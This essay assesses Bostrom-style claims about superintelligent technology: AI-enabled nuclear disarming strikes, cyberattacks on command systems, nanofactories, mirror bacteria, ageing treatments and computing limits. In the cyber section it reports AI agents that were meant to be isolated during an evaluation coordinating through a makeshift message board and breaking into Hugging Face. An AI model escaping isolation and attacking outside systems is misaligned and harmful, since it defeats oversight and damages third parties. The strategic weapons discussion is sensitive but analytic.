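*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides possible superweapons into two groups. Some, such as advanced drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Others would give it a "strategic monopoly" on power. These include sensors that make the ocean transparent, a way to find every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation. The short passage does not estimate how well any of these would work.

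Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a much more detailed analysis in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but prohibitively expensive, and that AI could reduce the expense. He doesn't assume superintelligence. His scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when AI can do most programming and routine office work and helps engineers with the rest. If that were enough to make a disarming strike affordable, a superintelligence would have an easier task.

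### Finding submarines

A submarine is easy to destroy once the attacker knows where it is. Pimpale suggests looking for submarines with radar satellites, since a moving submarine sometimes leaves a faint wake on the surface. Other satellites could use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, and underwater drones could follow any submarine the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a large radar constellation in 2028 and has funded research on underwater drones, but the drones still have trouble operating on their own.

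Lidar is the weakest part of the plan. Pimpale says lidar at certain frequencies can detect submarines down to 200 metres. In very clear ocean water, blue-green light loses roughly 3 per cent of its strength with every metre, so only about five millionths would be left after travelling 200 metres down and 200 back. In murkier water that absorbs 10 per cent per metre, less than a billionth of a billionth would be left. Better software can pick a weak signal out of noise, but only if enough light returns to the sensor.

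Occasional satellite sightings would not be enough either. Ten minutes after a sighting, a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 35 square kilometres, and after six hours the area would be 45,000 square kilometres. Pimpale's plan therefore relies heavily on the drones, so a defender would try hard to detect, block or destroy them.

However, Pimpale reports in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States could already detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. The Soviet Union survived this partly because it had many other weapons. A state worried about its submarines today could also move them somewhere an enemy can't easily reach. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively.

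### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning would know where they were. Pimpale therefore considers a disarming strike most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime. Most of the arsenal would be in fixed positions, and only a handful of submarines would be hidden at sea. A state that expected an attack would send its launchers onto the roads, and the attacker would then need radar satellites and fast image analysis to follow them.

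Decoys are a cheap defence. Suppose that a state hides 50 real launchers among 450 decoys, that the attacker cannot tell them apart, and that it can destroy 400 of the 500. The chance that it destroys all 50 real launchers is less than one in 100,000. But the decoys must match the real launchers in radar images, heat and movement, and nobody must leak which launchers are real. If an AI system found one consistent difference, all 450 decoys would be useless.

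Silos can't move, so their defence is strength. A standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. If the two are equal, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. If the missile becomes three times as accurate, so that C falls to a third of R, the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. R grows only with the cube root of the explosive power, so a tenfold gain in accuracy gives a warhead a thousand times weaker the same chance of destroying the silo.

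Pimpale cites 2017 work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War. He concludes that low-yield warheads with little fallout could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, and that leaders might then be more willing to order one.

Accuracy doesn't help if the missile fails. If one missile in ten fails, independently of the others, an attacker who wants a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each silo must aim three at every one. That comes to 1,200 warheads for the roughly 400 missiles the United States keeps in silos, a large share of the 1,700 or so that Russia deploys.

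The silos may also be empty by the time the warheads arrive, because a state with a launch-on-warning policy fires its missiles once its sensors detect an attack. Pimpale argues that an attacker could strike too quickly for this to work. A submarine near the coast can fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. The defender could respond by giving officers advance permission to fire or by automating the decision. Either would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

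### Stopping the missiles that survive

Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan viable, because even a very good strike would probably miss something. Present defences are far from adequate. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, stopping one warhead with 99.9 per cent confidence takes nine interceptors, so 44 are enough for four warheads. Each convincing decoy would also use up nine interceptors.

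His solution is thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, several times the number of all satellites now operating. The orbital force has to be this large because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so only a small fraction of the interceptors are within reach of a launch site when a missile takes off.

Whether this is affordable depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side buys. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side buying interceptors loses the spending race. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, that side would win.

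That is a hundredfold reduction, though, and the article predicts only about a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. The article's evidence doesn't quite support a tenfold reduction either. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

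They might. The prices of bought-in parts also include their makers' research costs. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand. He also leaves out robots. An industrial explosion would make large interceptor fleets much more plausible, but a rival with the same robots could build more missiles and decoys.

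Fearon adds that a nuclear bomb doesn't have to travel on an ordinary missile. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances underwater. States could also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide weapons near their targets in advance. Fearon thinks only something like near-universal mind control could guarantee success against a determined enemy with this many options.

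Fearon cites a stronger claim by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Geist argues that computer science itself rules out a disarming strike, because combining the data from all the necessary sensors is too hard for any computer. His argument is probably too strong. Results showing that a problem is too hard for computers usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and programs often find good approximate answers to such problems. But approximate answers are much less useful to an attacker who needs 99.9 per cent success against every weapon, especially when the defender is deliberately making the data worse.

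### Attacking the command system

An attacker who used a cyberattack to stop orders from reaching the launch crews would not need to hit each weapon separately. Opportunities for such an attack may be increasing, because the United States is replacing the old analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital equipment. Digital systems contain software flaws that an AI system might find. Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) notes that the replacement work has received less attention than the new missiles and submarines. But digital systems could also strengthen deterrence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists more reliable warning of attack among the possible benefits of AI.

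In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Jim Mitre (2025) gave the US Senate an example of what he called a "wonder weapon". He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. He said such a model might provide a sudden, decisive ability to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems.

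AI is already changing who can carry out cyberattacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues compared AI agents with people on offensive tasks in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). They concluded that the simpler tests are now too easy for the agents, and they recommend testing against skilled, active defenders. Chan and colleagues describe a real incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cyber evaluation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Military networks that are not connected to the internet are much harder targets than a company that is online.

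A disarming attack would also need to be predictable, and cyberattacks usually aren't. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, says they have had limited strategic effects so far because attackers can't confidently predict the results, secrecy rules get in their way, and they don't have enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That could be enough to cause enormous damage to power grids and hospitals, where not every attempt has to succeed, but it isn't enough to disarm a nuclear power, because the attacker would lose several cities if even one submarine still worked.

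Defenders can also keep the most important systems simple. Fearon recommends separating them more strictly from outside networks and using random code tables on paper. Separation isn't perfect, because people still carry equipment in and out, but it makes an attack slower and less certain. Even a successful attack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired the damage. A cyberattack also can't change the handwritten letter that British missile submarines carry, in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

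### Drones and the products of nanofactories

Small, cheap drones have already damaged part of a nuclear arsenal. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked long-range bombers parked in the open at several air bases. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft. But a drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive can't break through the cover of a missile silo or reach a submarine at sea.

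Mass-produced drones would matter more in an ordinary war. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. He accepts that AI could bring similar advantages against countries without nuclear weapons. But even brilliant designs need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree, so they wouldn't give a state an immediate advantage.

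Molecular manufacturing would remove much of the delay in building the weapons. The physicist Mark Gubrud warned in 1997 that this kind of production would make military balances unstable. The faster states can produce weapons, the larger the lead a head start gives. If two states double their stock of weapons every day and one starts a week earlier, it will have 128 times as many as the other. If they double every year, the same head start gives it about 1 per cent more. The physicist Jürgen Altmann argued in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006) for arms control before such weapons exist. Bostrom considered nanotechnology in human hands, used for war or terrorism, a serious threat to the survival of intelligent life on Earth.

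Fast production could also help with the hardest part of a disarming strike, which is finding submarines. Suppose that a one-kilogram device could detect a quiet submarine by sound from one kilometre away. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so an attacker who wanted one device per square kilometre would need 360 million of them. At roughly $20,000 each, the price of the floats that oceanographers now use to measure temperature and salinity, the network would cost more than $7 trillion. A nanofactory that started at one kilogram and doubled its output capacity daily would reach the necessary 360,000 tonnes in about four weeks. The devices would still need power, and they would have to spread across the oceans and report through water that blocks most radio signals, all of which would be hard to keep secret.

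A defender with its own nanofactories could fill the sea with decoys just as quickly, so molecular manufacturing would help most if only one side had it. Both sides would still need uranium or plutonium to make more nuclear weapons.

### Whether the defender could keep up

Fearon and Pimpale disagree largely about whether a threatened state could adapt in time. Fearon expects it to respond with more decoys, better-hidden weapons and new ways to deliver them. Pimpale agrees that a defender can usually preserve its ability to retaliate more easily than an attacker can remove it, but he thinks the side with better AI would improve its weapons faster than the other could adapt. He estimates that it could remove the other side's ability to retaliate two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

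Nuclear powers are already adapting. The Arms Control Association reports that a Chinese government paper published on 27 November accuses the United States of blurring the line between missile defence and attack, and describes improvements in China's early warning systems and its missiles' ability to get past defences. According to the Atlantic Council, American officials expect that by the mid-2030s China will match the number of warheads the United States can deploy. Pimpale's disarming strike would take place at that time, so an attacker should plan against the arsenals of 2035 rather than today's.

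AI can also make the defender's weapons harder to find. Hendrycks and his co-authors list a "fog of war machine" for creating elaborate deceptions among the superweapons that might undermine deterrence. But a state could use the same machine to hide its own launchers. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) takes a similar view of warfare in general, and advises the American military to use AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive opponents and resist cyberattack.

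Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear strategy, told 80,000 Hours that as long as deterrence lasts, even a state with a large lead in AI may not be able to dominate its nuclear-armed rivals completely. If AI undermines deterrence, they think it could make one state unrivalled. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a state to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Spaniards had many thousands of local allies and the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities.

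On this evidence, Bostrom's claim that advanced weapons could "probably" disarm a nuclear power is hard to justify for the weapons that people can now describe. Each of them has a fairly cheap countermeasure, and the attacker has to defeat all the countermeasures within minutes, on the first attempt. His claim becomes much more plausible if one side has molecular manufacturing and the other doesn't notice until it is too late to respond. A superintelligence might also invent a method that nobody has thought of, but Bostrom's list was supposed to contain only foreseeable technologies.

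Leaders may act on a threat that never becomes real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A commenter on Pimpale's article says states could shorten their decision times years before anyone builds the satellites and interceptors.

### Why biological attack is harder to answer

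A disease would be a poor way to disarm a nuclear power, because it would not reliably reach submarine crews who spend months at sea and might spread back to the country that released it. But as a means of killing people, it has an advantage over missiles and drones. Chan and colleagues point out that although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, viruses copy and spread themselves, while people must manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time.

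If every infected person infects two others within five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection, after 100 days. Moderna chose the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, and it took until April 2021 to give the first billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines worldwide. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine in a second would have saved only those first few days.

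Part of the remaining delay is avoidable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine was held almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Robots could also build vaccine factories sooner. Masks, clean indoor air and routine sewage monitoring could slow an outbreak before anyone has a vaccine, but governments would have to put most of these in place beforehand.

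Defenders have a better chance in cyberspace. Chan and colleagues expect defenses there to keep pace with attacks, since AI can speed up both. Once an AI system has repaired a flaw, companies can copy the repair to millions of computers almost as easily as an attacker can copy the attack. Hospitals and power stations may take much longer to install it, because they often use old equipment that they can't easily switch off.

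Fearon considers the spread of biological and chemical weapons to individuals and small groups a greater danger from AGI than a disarming strike. Small groups are also harder to deter than states, since they may have no cities to protect and their identities may be unknown.

Mirror bacteria are perhaps the most extreme biological danger that scientists have described. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognise microbes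 largely by the shapes of their molecules, and would often fail to recognise mirror molecules. The viruses and other organisms that normally limit bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade. It is also uncertain how well one would grow in nature, where it could not use some ordinary nutrients. They still recommended that nobody create one unless strong new evidence shows that it would be safe. Some drugs might protect individual patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. A superintelligence might make a mirror bacterium much sooner, and it wouldn't need a nanofactory, because a living cell already copies itself.

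## Life extension and the end of ageing

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to offer people indefinite lifespans through nanomedicine, in which molecular machines repair the body, or by uploading them into computers. Several other treatments for ageing have already reached human trials, and none needs molecular manufacturing. A treatment for ageing would have to go through human trials, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, but its trials could last for decades.

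### How the risk of death grows

People age in many ways, but the simplest measure is the risk of dying within a year. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that this risk grows exponentially during adult life. It now doubles about every eight years:

m(x) = m(30) × 2^((x − 30) / 8)

Here m(x) is the yearly risk of death at age x. If a 30-year-old has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying within the year, the formula gives 3.2 per cent at 70 and about 13 per cent at 86. At these rates, people who reach 30 live to about 75 on average, a little less than they actually do in rich countries.

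Ending ageing, in this sense, means stopping the risk of death from doubling repeatedly as people get older. Someone whose risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year would live another 1,000 years on average (1 / 0.001), but one in ten such people would die within about 105 years and half within about 690. At 0.05 per cent, roughly the risk of a young adult in a safe country, the average would be 2,000 years. People would still die of accidents, violence and the diseases that kill the young.

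Curing a disease without slowing ageing achieves far less, because people saved from one disease soon die of another. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, curing it has about the same effect as making everyone younger by

years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in some rich countries, so a complete cure would add only about three years to the average life there. Even preventing nearly all deaths at every age adds surprisingly little if the remaining risk keeps doubling:

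| Share of deaths prevented at every age | Years added to the average life |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

Slowing ageing itself extends life more. If the risk of dying doubled every 16 years after the age of 30 instead of every eight, people would live about 30 years longer on average.

The Gompertz law is a pattern in the data, not a law of nature. In 2018 Rochelle Buffenstein and her colleagues reported that the death rate of naked mole-rats, small rodents that can live for more than 30 years, did not rise with age. A mammal can apparently avoid this rise for a long time, but naked mole-rats' genes differ from ours in ways that a drug may not be able to copy.

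### Longevity escape velocity

People alive today might not need a complete cure for ageing. The British researcher Aubrey de Grey argued that an imperfect treatment could keep them alive until a better one arrived, which could then sustain them until the next. Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year every year.

The risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, so to cancel out that increase, medicine would have to halve the risk at each age every eight years, a fall of about 8.3 per cent a year. Death rates at older ages in rich countries have typically fallen by 1 or 2 per cent a year, which adds between one and a half and three months of life each year. Progress would have to be four to eight times faster.

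Even then, most old people would not live for centuries. At exactly escape velocity, a 70-year-old's risk of dying would stay at 3.2 per cent a year, which gives 31 more years on average, compared with about 13 if medicine did not improve. To expect to live another thousand years, the same person would need treatments that reduce the risk to that of a 30-year-old. Progress must also cover every cause of death, because if doctors could renew the whole body except the brain, people would still die when their brains failed.

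By the Gompertz formula, about seven in ten 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year delay in life extension. Some people see this as a reason to build a superintelligence sooner.

### Drugs, senescent cells and new organs

Rapamycin has some of the strongest animal evidence of any drug against ageing. Doctors already give it to transplant patients to prevent organ rejection. It blocks mTOR, a protein that makes cells grow when food is plentiful, and cells with less active mTOR recycle more of their damaged parts. In 2009 three American laboratories gave it to mice that were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to 60 human years. The age by which nine in ten mice had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. In 2025 a team in Europe gave mice rapamycin together with a cancer drug, trametinib, and lengthened their median life by about 30 per cent.

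Rapamycin may extend life less in people than in mice, because it suppresses cancer, which kills most laboratory mice, while people die of more varied causes. It can also weaken the immune system and raise blood sugar. A 48-week trial of low weekly doses in about a hundred healthy people found few serious problems, but the drug didn't reduce deep belly fat, which was the trial's main measure. No human trial has lasted long enough to show whether rapamycin extends life.

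Another approach is to remove senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing, often because of damage. Many of them release chemicals that inflame the tissue around them. In 2018 researchers at the Mayo Clinic and elsewhere gave old mice a pair of drugs, dasatinib and quercetin, that kill some of these cells. After treatment began, the mice lived 36 per cent longer than untreated ones. In 2020 the company Unity Biotechnology reported that in the best-known human test, its drug for senescent cells relieved knee arthritis no better than a placebo did. Senescent cells also help wounds to heal, so a treatment that removed all of them could do harm.

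Surgeons could also replace organs that wear out. Transplants already save lives, but donors are scarce, so companies have edited the genes of pigs to make their organs less likely to provoke the human immune system. One American, Tim Andrews, lived with a pig kidney for 271 days before his doctors had to remove it in October 2025. Kidney disease causes about 2 per cent of American deaths, and preventing all of them would add only about three months to average lifespan. To stop the risk of death from doubling with age, surgeons would have to replace most of the body, and replacing the whole brain would not preserve the person.

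### The first human trial of partial reprogramming

Every cell in the body carries nearly the same DNA, and chemical marks on and around the DNA help determine which genes each cell uses. These marks change with age. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins could turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming uses some of these proteins for a short time and aims to make the cell younger without changing its type.

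In June 2026, Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the first patient had received ER-100, a gene therapy for damage to the optic nerve. The treatment uses three of Yamanaka's four proteins. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that the company left out the fourth, c-MYC, because of its link to cancer. A disabled virus carries the genes for the other three into nerve cells at the back of the eye. According to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*, the patient then takes antibiotics for several weeks to switch the genes on.

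The trial of ER-100 will include about 18 people and will mainly test safety, although the doctors will also measure vision. Even if none of the 18 has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is fairly isolated from the rest of the body. It is also a much easier target than a whole person, because an eye has about a million of the nerve cells that ER-100 is meant to treat, while the body has roughly three trillion cells with a nucleus.

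David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist who co-founded Life Biosciences, thinks ageing results largely from cells losing information about which genes to use, rather than from irreversible damage. If ER-100 restores some sight, that would support his theory for one kind of cell, but it would be weaker evidence about ageing in tissues where damaged DNA or stiffened proteins may matter more.

The animal evidence is promising but easy to exaggerate. Earlier versions of the treatment improved vision in mice and monkeys. In a small experiment, the company Rejuvenate Bio gave the same three genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for the others. That more than doubled their remaining lifespan but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7 per cent. Mice have also developed tumours or died of liver and gut failure when researchers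 left reprogramming genes on for too long.

### Machines in the bloodstream

Only nanomedicine depends on molecular manufacturing. Robert Freitas, whose book on the subject Bostrom cites, has designed several medical machines in detail. His 1998 design, the respirocyte, would be a hollow sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, made of 18 billion atoms in a diamond-like structure. It would store oxygen at about 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and release it when sensors detected that the surrounding tissue needed more. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells.

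The respirocyte would help someone survive a heart attack, but would not slow ageing. Freitas has proposed other machines for that, which would enter cells and replace their chromosomes with newly made copies. If each machine took a day to treat one cell, a trillion of them could treat all of the body's three trillion nucleated cells in three days. If each were three thousandths of a millimetre across, together they would fill about a tablespoon, an amount a nanofactory could easily make.

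Nobody has built any of these machines, so there is no animal or human evidence for them. The body is also a bad place for stiff machinery, as Richard Jones argued, because proteins stick to surfaces and the immune system attacks foreign objects. Researchers would still have to learn what to repair, because old cells differ from young ones in thousands of ways, some harmful, some harmless and some that help the cell to cope. A nanofactory wouldn't provide this knowledge, so nanomedicine would need much of the same biological research as the other treatments, followed by trials.

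### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved

Rentosertib shows how much of a drug's development AI can already speed up. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease mostly of older people in which the lungs become scarred. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, the drug entered human trials in 2022, about 30 months after the AI identified the target.

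A phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China followed. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four equal groups, three taking different doses of the drug and one taking a placebo. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. With only about 18 people in each group, the improvement is encouraging but far from certain, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

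In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib, with treatment lasting 52 weeks. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) lists a planned enrollment of 320. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years "under favorable conditions". If all goes well, the drug will have taken about ten years to go from target to approval, with only the first two and a half before human trials. An AI that did all the early work instantly would have shortened the process by about a quarter.

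Other AI-discovered drugs have done well in early trials and no better than usual in later ones. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. About 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, close to the historical rate. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a drug is safe, while phase 2 tests whether it helps patients. This suggests that AI has become good at designing molecules but not yet at understanding disease.

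But the sample is small, and companies don't have to report their failures. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most of these drugs act on well-studied biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *AI in Drug Discovery* also lists a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals that had little effect, and one that Exscientia abandoned after a competitor's results suggested it wouldn't work.

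About 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 eventually win approval, and the median time in human trials is 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If AI raised the success rate in phase 1 from about 52 to 88 per cent and changed nothing else, the overall rate would rise only to about 13 per cent. To raise it much further, a superintelligence would need to predict which drugs will help patients. That would avoid many failed trials, but the successful drugs would still have to go through human trials.

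### Why proof takes human time

A researcher can find out in about three years whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice. People live about 30 times as long. Researchers don't have to wait for everyone in a trial to die, but they need enough deaths to compare the two groups. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

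deaths = 31 / (ln r)²

where r is the death rate of the treated group divided by that of the untreated group. A drug that slows ageing has almost no effect on r at first, because the two groups start with the same risk and drift apart slowly. Suppose that a drug makes ageing half as fast and that everyone in the trial is 70 at the start:

| Length of trial | Reduction in the death rate over the trial | Participants needed |
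|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 2 million |
| 2 years | 4% | 240,000 |
| 5 years | 11% | 14,000 |
| 10 years | 21% | 1,500 |

A rich society with robot nurses might run the trial with two million people, but it would first need good reason to think the drug was safe for all of them. A one-year trial in 30-year-olds would need about 30 times as many people, because they die far less often.

Treatments that reverse ageing would be much easier to test. If a treatment immediately lowered the death rate of 70-year-olds to that of 62-year-olds, a one-year trial would need only about 2,600 people. This supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that better drugs would need less testing. But a one-year trial can't show whether the benefit lasts 50 years, or whether reprogrammed cells turn cancerous after ten.

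Researchers have planned a trial of metformin, a common diabetes drug, that would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. They would count new cases of several age-related diseases as well as deaths, which could produce a result sooner than counting deaths alone. They have spent years looking for funding. More money would end that delay, but the trial would still take about six years.

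### Whether a blood test could replace the wait

Most of the wait would be unnecessary if a test after a few months could predict how much longer people would live. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, formulas that estimate a person's "biological age" from chemical marks on DNA or proteins in the blood. Researchers usually build a clock by finding the patterns that go with each age in a large population. As *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors* explains, they then treat the gap between a person's clock age and actual age as a sign of faster or slower ageing. A weakness of this method is that a clock that predicted actual age perfectly would never show a gap, so it would be useless for medicine.

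Newer ageing clocks are better at predicting death. In *Turning back time*, Johnson and Sinclair (2026) found 41 human studies that tested treatments against at least one of these clocks. Drugs, supplements, lifestyle changes and even psychological treatments could all lower a person's clock age. All of these may slow ageing, but the clocks may also respond to things like inflammation, which can improve without any change in how fast someone ages.

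Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six clocks, and *Convergent Geroscience* describes consistent shifts in all the treated groups. But these patients had a serious lung disease that changes the proteins in the blood, so a drug that treated only the disease could make them look younger on a clock. *Anti-Obesity Medications in Longevity and Aesthetic Medicine* is cautious about similar evidence for the weight-loss drug semaglutide. It slowed several clocks in a randomised trial, but the participants had an unusual build-up of fat linked to HIV and the analysis was exploratory.

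A test can predict death very well in untreated people and still mislead doctors about a treatment. People with high HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by 72 per cent, but in a trial of 15,000 people, 58 per cent more died on the drug than without it. Doctors can, however, judge an HIV drug within months by the amount of virus in the blood, because trials showed that lowering it keeps patients alive.

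To replace a long trial, an ageing clock would have to pass a series of checks:

- Different laboratories get the same result from the same sample. At a 2025 conference that *Toward actionable interventions in human aging (12th ARDD meeting, 2025)* summarises, a speaker from a testing company warned of a "reproducibility crisis".
- It predicts deaths among people whose data played no part in building it.
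- When a treatment changes the clock, the death rate later changes by about the amount the clock predicted.
- This remains true for treatments that work in different ways, including some that turn out to be harmful.

The last two checks are the hardest, because they require treatments with a known effect on lifespan. A superintelligence could start with frozen blood from old trials of statins, blood-pressure drugs and torcetrapib, where researchers already know which participants died. Testing a clock on these samples might take months instead of decades. But those drugs mostly act on heart disease, so a clock that passed might still fail for a treatment that rejuvenates cells. *Proteomic ageing clocks* (Reisman, Jacques and colleagues, 2026) notes that most protein clocks use blood and can measure the state of muscle only indirectly. The same is probably true of the brain.

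### A lifespan of 150 within a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and that this might double the human lifespan to about 150. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled during the twentieth century, that some drugs lengthen the lives of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks what researchers most need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing.

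The twentieth century is a poor guide to future gains in life expectancy, as Amodei partly admits, because much of its gain came from saving children. A child saved from measles gains a whole adult life, but medicine cannot repeat that gain once nearly all children survive. To raise the average age at death from 75 to 150, medicine would have to prevent about 99.85 per cent of deaths at every age, or slow ageing to about a quarter of its present speed from the age of 30. The best drug combinations in mice have had far smaller effects. The turtles are evidence that long life is possible, but weaker evidence that a treatment could give it to an adult human.

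Jay Olshansky and his colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. Life expectancy was still rising in most of these places, but more slowly than before. They concluded that no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100. The Gompertz law helps explain the slowdown, because each extra year of life now requires another cut of about 8 per cent in everyone's risk of death.

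However, Olshansky's team explicitly made an exception for treatments that markedly slow ageing, and Amodei expects such treatments. The trend is therefore strong evidence against reaching 150 by curing one disease after another, but we can infer little from it about what a superintelligence could do to ageing itself. The trials of rapamycin and ER-100 are more relevant to that question, but so far they show only that some of the tools can be tried in people.

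A superintelligence could plausibly have several good treatments in trials within a few years. If one made old people measurably healthier, many would take it without waiting for proof that it lengthens life. A prediction that the human lifespan will double within a decade can only mean that by then there will be a treatment that seems likely to double it, since the oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122, and a 75-year-old who began treatment in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2110.

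## Computers, brain emulation, cryonics and space probes

Bostrom's list also includes uploading and cryonics, two ways to outlive the body without a cure for ageing. Uploading would need very powerful computers, which come first on his list and could also make the superintelligence more capable.

### How little energy a computer can use

Electricity limits how much computing anyone can do, so the energy that each operation uses matters a great deal. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information gives off at least this much heat:

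E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a bit sets it to zero whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so erasing the bit must heat the surroundings, which makes them more disordered.

Today's chips use far more energy than this limit requires. By Nvidia's figures, its Blackwell Ultra data-centre chip performs 1.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts, or about 9 × 10^-14 joules per operation. That is about 30 million times the minimum for one bit, but each operation involves many bits. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a four-bit operation must switch at least 30 transistors. If each discards one bit, the chip uses about a million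 times the minimum for that many bits.

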